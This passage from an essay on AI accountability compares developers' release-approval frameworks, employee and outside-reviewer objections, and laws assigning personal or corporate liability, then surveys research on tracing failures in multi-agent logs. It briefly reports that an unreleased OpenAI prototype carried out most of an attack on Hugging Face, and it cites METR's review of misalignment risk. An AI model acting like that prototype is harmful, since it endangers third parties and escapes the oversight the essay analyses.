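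### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic had promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it doesn't commit to following those recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

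This may be right, but it weakens the position of anyone inside the company who wants to refuse. Under the old promise, an employee could point to a missing safeguard and say that the company had already ruled out going ahead, much as OpenAI's responders can point to its 30-minute rule for alerts. Now the employee has to argue that the risks outweigh the benefits, and colleagues can disagree in good faith. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic can use a Risk Report to signal that the industry's risk is unacceptably high and still decide to proceed.

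Anthropic still commits to delaying its most capable models if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, or if every competitor at the same level can make a strong case that its own models are safe. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met. It says it may also pause in other circumstances.

The policy also covers a company's version of the excuse Thompson rejected, that somebody else would have done it anyway. A developer might argue that releasing a dangerous model adds little risk because competitors' models are just as dangerous. This argument is better for a company than for the bank's analyst, because the extra harm from a model does depend on what else people can use. Anthropic allows the argument but requires more approval when it plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. Both the board and the Trust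 must then approve the Risk Report.

In such a case, the board and the Trust would each have the power to refuse. But the policy doesn't specify who judges how large a role the argument played. If a chief executive and an officer considered it a minor point, they could make the decision without the board or the Trust.

OpenAI has a similar exception. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The board doesn't have to approve the change.

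### Google DeepMind's procedure

Many other developers have published safety policies; METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve when Anthropic's was at version 2.2. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* outlines the process under one of them, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Staff first run early-warning tests and assess the risk without safeguards. They then add safeguards and assess the remaining risk, and someone must decide whether to accept it.

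The February 2025 version of Google's framework assigns that decision to internal governance bodies, such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. A model that has reached a dangerous level of capability can go on general release only after the appropriate body approves its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. On paper, these councils have a stronger power to refuse than OpenAI's advisers, because the release needs their approval. But the framework doesn't specify what happens if a senior Google executive disagrees with them.

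| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025 | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, February 2025 |
| Who tests | Staff, sometimes with outside experts | Staff, sometimes with outside experts | Staff, starting with early-warning tests |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Authors and internal critics of the Risk Report | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and Trust | An internal council |
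| Who can overrule | The board | The board, through its general authority over the company | Not specified |
| If they disagree | The chief executive's decision stands unless the board reverses it | No rule | No rule |

### Training and internal use

A rule about releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the activity came from a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The companies' frameworks cover some models before release. OpenAI's framework applies to agents that only its staff use, if those agents are a substantial advance in capability. It also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the highest level, Critical.

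In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might already have reached it for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI had by then paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework.

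The pause is good evidence that someone at OpenAI can stop training, at least after a public failure. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run. That would create a decision point in the middle of training, but its value would depend on whether anyone could reject the documentation and keep the run switched off. OpenAI's planned rules on pausing and restarting tests might settle that question.

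Anthropic's Risk Reports cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, including any Anthropic uses for large-scale autonomous research. But the company has 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that an internal model belongs in this group, and it waits until the next Risk Report to review some decisions to use a model internally. Such a review can show whether the decision was reasonable, but it cannot prevent the model's first weeks of use.

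In version 3 of its framework (September 2025), Google extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

### Microsoft's test in India

Even a review board with the authority to block releases can only block those it knows about. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of its search engine Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed the new version contained an unreleased version of GPT-4.

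Microsoft first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that small trials had included some results from an early version of GPT-4. It also confirmed that the board had not reviewed the trials beforehand, though the board approved them later.

The board's later approval was a weak safeguard because the trials had already happened. Members who refused then would have been accusing colleagues of a breach as well as rejecting a test. If the trials had done serious harm, an investigator would focus on whoever at Microsoft had started them without asking the board, rather than on the board.

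A technical lock would make such a bypass harder. The company could set its servers to block customers' access to a model until the reviewers had entered their approval. Someone with enough access could still remove the lock, but only deliberately, and the company could record who did it.

### Employees who object

Whether a refusal would hold became a more pressing question in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

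Two dozen anonymous sources can't establish how common these views are, and some of the sources may work elsewhere. Still, these people have knowledge that an outside critic lacks, though most of them don't have the authority to stop a release. An engineer who declines to work on one can usually expect a colleague to take over. Hundreds of engineers declining together would be much harder to replace. OpenAI's board faced a similar threat in 2023, when most of the company's employees said they might quit unless it reinstated Sam Altman as CEO.

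Both companies protect some kinds of objection. At OpenAI, any employee can report a suspected breach of the *Preparedness Framework* and ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports of breaches and promises to protect people from retaliation for making them. At least one board member must be able to receive reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

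These protections mainly help someone who thinks the company broke its rules. The employees in Mills's article may instead worry that the company could follow every rule and still release something dangerous. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes a general forum for safety concerns where an employee could raise this worry, but nobody has to halt a release while considering it. That employee would be in much the same position as the OpenAI staff who urged their managers to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

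An objector also needs to know what the company found. Anthropic used to share its unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had ordinary security clearance. Since July 2026 it has had to share the unredacted versions with at least 200 employees, while others with clearance receive a minimally redacted version. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to share across a growing workforce, which is a fair concern when the reports describe security measures. But fewer employees can now check whether the published conclusions follow from the evidence.

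Both companies replied to Mills. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. That delay is an example of a refusal that took effect, though it came from the company, not from an employee who had been overruled.

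### Outside reviewers

Outsiders have even less authority, though they have less reason to fear for their jobs. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

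That is strong criticism of the evidence executives rely on, but it did not require anyone to withdraw a model. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers can recommend ways to reduce a risk and publish their disagreements, but the company makes the decision.

The timetable makes it harder for outside reviewers to influence a decision. The chief executive and the officer normally approve a Risk Report before the board and the Trust see it, and reviewers receive it within a week of the board and the Trust. Anthropic then asks for comments within 30 days, so the reviewers' findings could appear more than five weeks after the approval. The company says it will try to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, which would at least let the directors read the criticism in time.

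The Trust can reject Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and since April 2026 it has been able to request a review itself. If the Trust doesn't request one, the policy guarantees a review only when a report covers extremely capable models and the public version leaves out important information.

OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Working on site should give the assessors the knowledge they need to judge a model, but a chief executive or board would still have to be willing to act on their warnings.

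### The case for leaving the decision with the chief executive

There are good reasons to let one person make the final decision. If OpenAI releases a model that does harm, its framework shows that the chief executive or his delegate approved the release, but nobody outside the company can say who approved the restart of its tests in July. Giving each member of a ten-person committee a veto would bring back the problem of many hands. Each member could also block a useful model with little personal risk, since people rarely blame an adviser when a medical discovery arrives a year late.

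The chief executive can also move staff and computing power to fix a problem, whereas a safety committee can only report it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which someone who controls the budget has to approve. In an emergency, one person can act faster than a committee. If competitors really would press ahead, as Anthropic argues, someone has to weigh the danger of a release against the danger of falling behind.

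These arguments are stronger for letting the chief executive stop a model than for letting him release one over his experts' objections. Investors will question him about a delay, he may have a large financial interest in the decision, and his knowledge comes largely from reports that other people wrote. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic recognises that no insider should have unlimited trust. For models that can automate AI research, it calls for controls that would prevent even a chief executive from getting around the rules on their use.

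*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version of OpenAI's policy, proposes that four groups would all have to sign off on a risky release, and that any one of them could stop everything in an emergency until the company had considered the problem properly. It contrasts this with the Challenger launch, where engineers could advise but had no veto. It also warns that a company can easily ignore such a system if it isn't committed to it.

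A limited right to pause would keep more of the advantages of a single decision-maker. For example, the head of testing could be allowed to hold a release for two weeks by giving written reasons, and only the chief executive could lift the hold early, also in writing and with a copy to the board. The chief executive would still have the final say but could no longer claim to have missed the warning, and the directors would learn of the dispute while they could still reverse the decision.

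## Laws that attach the duty to a person

An AI company largely decides who can stop a release, and it can reassign that power by rewriting its policy. Some laws limit this freedom by punishing a person who had the authority to prevent a harm and didn't use it, or by requiring a company to give somebody the power to stop a system. Others let the company choose the person and only rule out certain excuses.

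### Officers who could have prevented a violation

American food and drug law has one of the strictest of these rules. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated the conviction of the president of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs were adulterated or misbranded. According to the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, Dotterweich had no personal connection with the illegal shipments. He ran the business and had told his employees to fill doctors' orders. The Court held that everyone with a "responsible share" in an unlawful shipment commits the offence, even if they don't know anything is wrong.

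Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine. The Court set out its limits in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found rodent droppings and gnawed food in the Baltimore warehouse. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. He consulted the company's head of legal affairs, who told him that the vice-president for Baltimore was dealing with it. In March the inspectors found the warehouse cleaner but still infested.

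Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could have done nothing more constructive. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. An appeals court overturned the conviction because the jury might have convicted him without finding that he had done anything wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court restored it by six votes to three.

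Under the Court's test, prosecutors must show that an officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. They need not show that he knew about it. If the officer produces evidence that he was "powerless", the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to act. Park's lawyers never asked the judge to explain this defence to the jury. It might not have helped him, since the Court observed that a president could fix elementary problems in 16 warehouses even if nobody could control daily conditions in 874 shops.

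The test covers whether a person had the authority to prevent the harm and whether using it would have worked, but not whether they knew about the problem or had time to act. An executive therefore gains nothing by leaving reports unread, but the law can also convict somebody who had no warning. Justice Frank Murphy objected to this in Dotterweich's case, writing that "guilt is personal" and that nobody had shown that Dotterweich knew about the drugs.

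Park is a weaker example of punishment without fault, because Mr. Park had good reason to doubt his arrangements before anyone inspected Baltimore. He had received the 1970 letter, and almost the same people handled sanitation in both cities. Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented, agreed that an officer can be guilty if he neglects a duty of care, but objected that the trial judge had not told the jury to look for neglect. The judge told them to decide whether Park had a "responsible relation" to the situation, which Stewart thought amounted to telling them to convict him if they thought he was guilty.

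The objection is stronger when the penalty is larger than $250. The act allowed up to a year in prison for a first offence. In 2015 a judge sentenced Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg business that caused a salmonella outbreak, to three months in prison each. They had pleaded guilty as responsible officers without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

The doctrine does not cover AI in general, but software that diagnoses patients can count as a medical device under the same act, so an executive who sold a defective diagnostic model could face the same test as Park. If banking had a similar rule, it would apply to the director who bought the AI agent for the painter's bank, because he could have cancelled the project at any time. It would probably not apply to the analyst, who had no authority to delay the launch.

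### Senior managers at British banks

Britain requires more proof of fault and identifies the manager before anything goes wrong. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. The government later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms.

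Regulators must approve each senior manager before that manager starts work. The firm submits a statement of responsibilities for each manager, listing the parts of the business that person answers for. A bank must also supply a map of how all the responsibilities fit together, and it must allocate responsibility for its policy on financial crime. If the painter's bank were British, a regulator would know from the start which senior manager to question about the agent. The head of fraud operations might well report to that manager.

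When a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the senior manager in charge of that area if they did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament originally required managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but in 2016 it shifted the burden of proof to the regulator.

The "reasonable steps" test takes account of knowledge and time, which the American doctrine leaves out. A regulator considers what the manager knew or ought to have known, whether they delegated to suitable people, and whether they checked on those people afterwards. Park might have failed this test too, since he had delegated and then received a warning that the delegation was not working, but Dotterweich would have had a better chance of passing.

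Regulators have penalised few senior managers in the regime's first decade. The case most relevant to AI concerns TSB, a British bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018. The system failed and locked many people out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not obtained enough assurance that the system's supplier, Sabis, was ready to run it. An executive who accepts an AI vendor's word that its agent is ready would be in a similar position.

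A short list of penalties could mean that managers have become more careful because they know they could be penalized too, or that regulators find it too difficult to prove what reasonable steps would have been. The regime also applies only when the firm has broken a rule, so it would not hold the manager responsible if closing the painter's account was a mistake that broke no rule.

British regulators have not created a separate senior manager role for AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers, said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including this regime. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this as a wait-and-see approach. It asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how much assurance senior managers need about an AI system to meet their duty. This is difficult because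 a manager may be unable to find out why a model reached a particular decision. A fair standard would cover what the manager can find out, such as how often the model is wrong, which customers it is wrong about and who can switch it off.

### Overseers under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its duties on organisations, but two of its articles describe a person with something close to the power to refuse. Both articles apply to high-risk AI systems, which include many that employers use to choose staff or lenders use to judge borrowers.

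The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a provider, the organisation that supplies a system under its name, to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Where appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output in any given case, and to halt it with a stop button or similar means.

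The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

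The two articles cover authority, knowledge and whether a refusal takes effect, but neither mentions time. A reviewer could have good training, full authority and a stop button, and still face 300 cases a day. A court might decide that the "necessary support" includes enough colleagues to share the work, or that nobody can oversee a system effectively at twenty seconds a case. But the deployer is still free to organise its own staff, so it could argue that it can decide how many cases each reviewer handles.

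The rule is strictest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it counts as disproportionate under the law. The exception removes the safeguard from some of the cases where a false match could do the most harm.

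Some companies may satisfy the law's wording without giving anyone real power. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, warns that firms tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". A log of how often overseers reversed the system's decisions and how long they spent on each case would be better evidence than a chart.

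These articles do not make the overseer personally liable. The provider or deployer faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The fines give a company a reason to equip its overseers properly, but they do not stop it from publicly blaming or dismissing an overseer.

The painter would probably get no help from either article. The act's list of high-risk systems includes those that judge creditworthiness, with an exception for those that detect financial fraud, but does not include systems that close accounts on suspicion of money laundering.

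### When the duties apply

Companies do not yet have to comply with either article. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the change to 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline.

| Type of high-risk system | Duties now apply from |
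|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as employment and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. A company that follows a published standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Without a standard on oversight, it has to work out for itself what effective oversight involves.

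The Omnibus mainly delayed the duty. In the text of Article 26 reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the sentence about competence, training and authority is the same after the amendments as before. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels only gained time. She thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it demands too little could make the same complaint, since a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects in early 2027 will have no right to an overseer who could have reversed the decision.

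### A score that counts as the decision

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies to some of these cases. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve the computer's recommendations. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a version of this arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

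A lender had refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some of the data. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

The CJEU rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Because the score played "a determining role", the judges held that producing it was itself a decision under Article 22. Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent.

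Their reasoning depends on who held the information. If the lender alone had made a decision, OQ could have demanded an explanation only from the lender, which generally did not have one. SCHUFA had the explanation but would not have had to give it to her. The bankers who told Lee and colleagues that they could not explain their software's refusals were in the same position as this lender.

The ruling gives investigators a reason to ignore job titles and look at how often people depart from a system's recommendations. If the reviewer at the painter's bank approved nearly every closure the agent proposed, the painter could argue that the agent's output was the decision and that her approval was a formality. UnitedHealth's defence that its physicians decide what care is necessary would face a similar test in Europe, and an internal target of staying within 1% of the tool's prediction would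 count against that defence.

The judges did not specify how much reliance is too much. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the result depends on the German court's description of lenders as drawing "strongly" on the score. The ruling would presumably apply to a bank that followed the score 99% of the time, but it is less clear whether it would apply at 80%. A lender could also have its staff overrule a few scores for appearances. The ruling identifies a company that must explain itself, but not anyone inside it who approved the scoring method.

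### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has instead removed a defence. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed somebody. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, they may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The bill was largely a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, found no case in which the excuse had worked. Its example of a failed attempt comes from Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could fly to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

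TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even evidence that another company was at fault. The final law addresses this concern by expressly allowing evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable and how much others were to blame.

Those exceptions are fair, but they let a developer use much of the old excuse in different words. The developer can't say that its agent acted on its own, but it can still say that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which is close to Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap. Unlike the old excuse, a claim about foreseeability leads to evidence about people, including what they had tested and which warnings they had read.

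The law also does not stop a company from blaming the person closest to the harm. It allows evidence of other people's fault, so a car maker can still point to the driver, and a software company to the customer who approved the agent's action. Anyone who sues still has to prove the rest of the case. In most cases the law will only confirm what a court would have decided anyway, though the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls it a "simple but powerful guardrail".

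A victim also needs somebody to sue. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a proposal by three Harvard researchers to classify AI systems the way medieval English law classified animals, by how dangerous they are and whether anyone owns them. In their scheme, a city's chatbot is like a pet dog, and a system that sets priorities in an emergency room is like a dangerous dog whose owner must keep it under control. Open models that thousands of people have copied and altered are like foxes, which nobody owns, and a dangerous system that no one controls is like a wolf. California's law works well for the systems classed as dogs, but barring an excuse achieves little if there is no defendant to make it.

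### Safety laws without a named person

California and New York have also passed laws aimed at the companies that train the most powerful models. Neither makes a particular employee liable for a release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but it doesn't have to name anyone. OpenAI's framework, for example, assigns responsibility to two companies in its group rather than to an individual. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from the developer for each violation.

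SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, went further. It would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance and to keep the ability to shut a model down completely. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 similarly required developers to designate senior staff. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it much closer to SB 53, and the revised law takes effect in January 2027.

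Designating someone responsible for compliance would have been a modest step in any case, because a compliance officer can check that the company followed its framework and still have no authority over a release the framework allows.

SB 53 does more for people who object. It protects employees who assess serious risks from retaliation if they report a danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An executive who had received a report would find it harder to claim ignorance later, though a quarterly report could arrive after the release it warned about.

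### Should the person or the company pay?

The laws pick out different people and organisations and expect different things of them.

| Law | Who answers | What they must have been able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | An officer | Prevent or correct the violation |
| Senior Managers Regime | The manager assigned to the area | Take reasonable steps to prevent it |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Provider and deployer | Give an overseer the means to intervene |
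| GDPR, Article 22 | The company that made the decision, or a decisive score | Explain it and comply with the limits on automation |
| AB 316 | Whoever developed, modified or used the AI | Whatever the ordinary law of the claim requires |
| SB 53 | A large developer | Publish and follow a safety framework |

Most of them put the cost on a company, which can usually afford to compensate the victims. Few Tesla employees could have paid the *Benavides* award against the company. Victims also don't have to find out who approved what. The California Senate Judiciary Committee adds that potential liability gives companies a financial reason to test their products and watch for problems.

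A company makes decisions only through people, and a fine on the company may not affect them. In Dotterweich's case, the Court quoted a congressional committee's remark that some manufacturers treated fines as "a license fee for the conduct of an illegitimate business". Shareholders bear much of the cost, and customers and staff may bear some of it through higher prices and lower pay. The executive who approved the product may have moved to another company.

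A personal penalty can stop a launch that a much larger company fine would not. Suppose a bank would gain £4 million by launching an agent without a trial, but would face a 5% chance of a £20 million fine. The expected fine is £1 million, so the launch still looks profitable. Suppose also that the manager who must approve it would earn a £50,000 bonus, but would face a 5% chance of a ban that would cost her £2 million in future earnings. Her expected loss is £100,000, twice the bonus, so she has a good reason to insist on a trial.

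With the same figures, she would also refuse a sound agent if she could not rule out a ban. A manager who is personally at risk may reject useful systems, demand paperwork that protects only her, or have a junior colleague sign instead. Good candidates may decline the job. These dangers are greatest under a rule like the American one, where an officer can be guilty without knowing about the violation. A reasonable-steps rule reduces them by showing managers how to avoid liability, but it also gives them less reason to look for problems.

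A personal fine only works as intended if the person pays it. The FCA does not allow a firm to pay an employee's regulatory fine. American companies can often reimburse an officer who acted in good faith, in which case the shareholders pay. A ban or a prison sentence can't be transferred to the company, which may be why executives fear them more than fines.

Another objection to concentrating on individuals is political. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue that attention is limited, and that moral criticism of individuals crowds out demands for reform. They mean people who use AI, such as students and office workers. Their argument also fits the prosecution of Uber's safety driver, but it is a much weaker objection to holding executives responsible, because a chief executive who had to defend a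 release in court would draw attention to the company's decisions.

People who sue AI companies have mostly named the organisation as the defendant, not its executives. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined, names seven defendants connected with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and no executives. Suing the companies makes sense because the plaintiffs want a court order changing what the companies do, and an order against one executive would in practice stop having any effect when that executive left. Congress may widen the choice of whom to hold liable. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want criminal as well as civil liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Congress would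 still have to decide whether an executive must have known of the danger, as Murphy wanted, or only have had the authority to prevent it.

A legal system can use both kinds of liability. After TSB's failure, the bank paid its customers £32.7 million in compensation, and the regulators fined both the bank and Abarca. His fine was less than 0.2% of the bank's, but it was useful because the regulator had to publish what he was responsible for, what he had failed to check and what a careful person in his job would have done. The regulator took five years to publish this, which is too slow to help a bank that needs to know what to ask the supplier of its next system.

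## Tracing a decision through layers of automated systems

In the TSB case, people made most of the decisions that the regulators examined. Finding the accountable person becomes harder when models make many of the decisions and pass their results to other models.

Suppose the agent at the painter's bank consists of three models that run in sequence. The first summarizes a customer's transactions, the second turns the summary into a risk score, and the third uses the score to decide whether to propose closing the account. The first model describes the painter's cash payments as "structured deposits", meaning payments split up to stay below a reporting limit. The second gives him a score of 92 out of 100, which would be reasonable if the summary were true. The third proposes the closure, and the reviewer approves it.

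If the bank recorded only the score and the closure, nobody could trace the closure to the mistaken summary, because many different summaries could have produced a 92. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general problem in AI supply chains, the networks of companies that provide one another with models, data and tools. Companies also train models on other models' outputs, which can carry an error into a product whose maker never dealt with the company where the error began. To trace the closure, the bank needs a log of what each model received and produced.

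### Finding the agent and the step

When a group of AI agents fails a task, somebody still has to search the log for the agent and the step that caused the failure. Researchers call this failure attribution, and developers usually do it by hand. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could do it instead.

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 systems, whose agents had been answering questions that required work such as browsing websites and reading files. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs. Before they discussed the difficult cases, each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

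The labels apply a version of the but-for test. A step is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest is labeled as the decisive error.

Zhang and colleagues tried three methods with GPT-4o. They showed it the whole log at once, showed it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly asked it which half of the log contained the mistake. Showing the whole log was best for finding the agent that made the mistake, with 53.5% accuracy, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Going step by step was best for finding the step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

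Newer models do much better without any special method. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models released that year, using simple prompts. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of the short logs from Who&When and 25% to 39% of the long ones.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) improved on simple prompting by first mapping which steps used information from which earlier steps. The method then lists suspicious steps, follows each one's effects through the map, and asks a model which correction would have made the task succeed. In one example, agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten rankings. At step 12, an agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent left that film out and included the one below it, and at step 19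 the system answered five instead of six. The method correctly picked step 16 rather than step 19, where the wrong answer first appeared.

| Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 methods | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, with a map of dependencies, 2026 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Runs with a planted error, same method | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Long runs, averaging 156 steps, 2026 | 52.3% | 23.6% |

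The third row probably overstates how well the method works. Researchers made those logs by planting a known error in a run, and a model shown the whole log already found the right step in about 70% of them. Natural failures often contain several mistakes that could each be blamed for the failure.

The last row comes from *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026). Its method selects the steps that contributed to the final result and gives the model those in detail, with a brief outline of the rest. On 1,140 long runs, it found the exact step more often than the other methods tested, but was still wrong more than three times out of four. Its answer was within five steps of the right one only 36% of the time. A bank's agents could easily produce logs this long.

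Some of the difficulty may be that models' answers don't reflect all the information in their internal activity. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activity of small open models. One model with 7 billion parameters found the faulty step in at most 14% of short logs when asked, but a probe found it in 48%. The probes had learned from labelled logs in the same dataset, so part of their advantage may come from that training. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, found that the raw internal signals they examined barely separated the faulty step from the others. A second network they trained to interpret such signals outperformed every rival they tested on four datasets.

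### Which mistake counts

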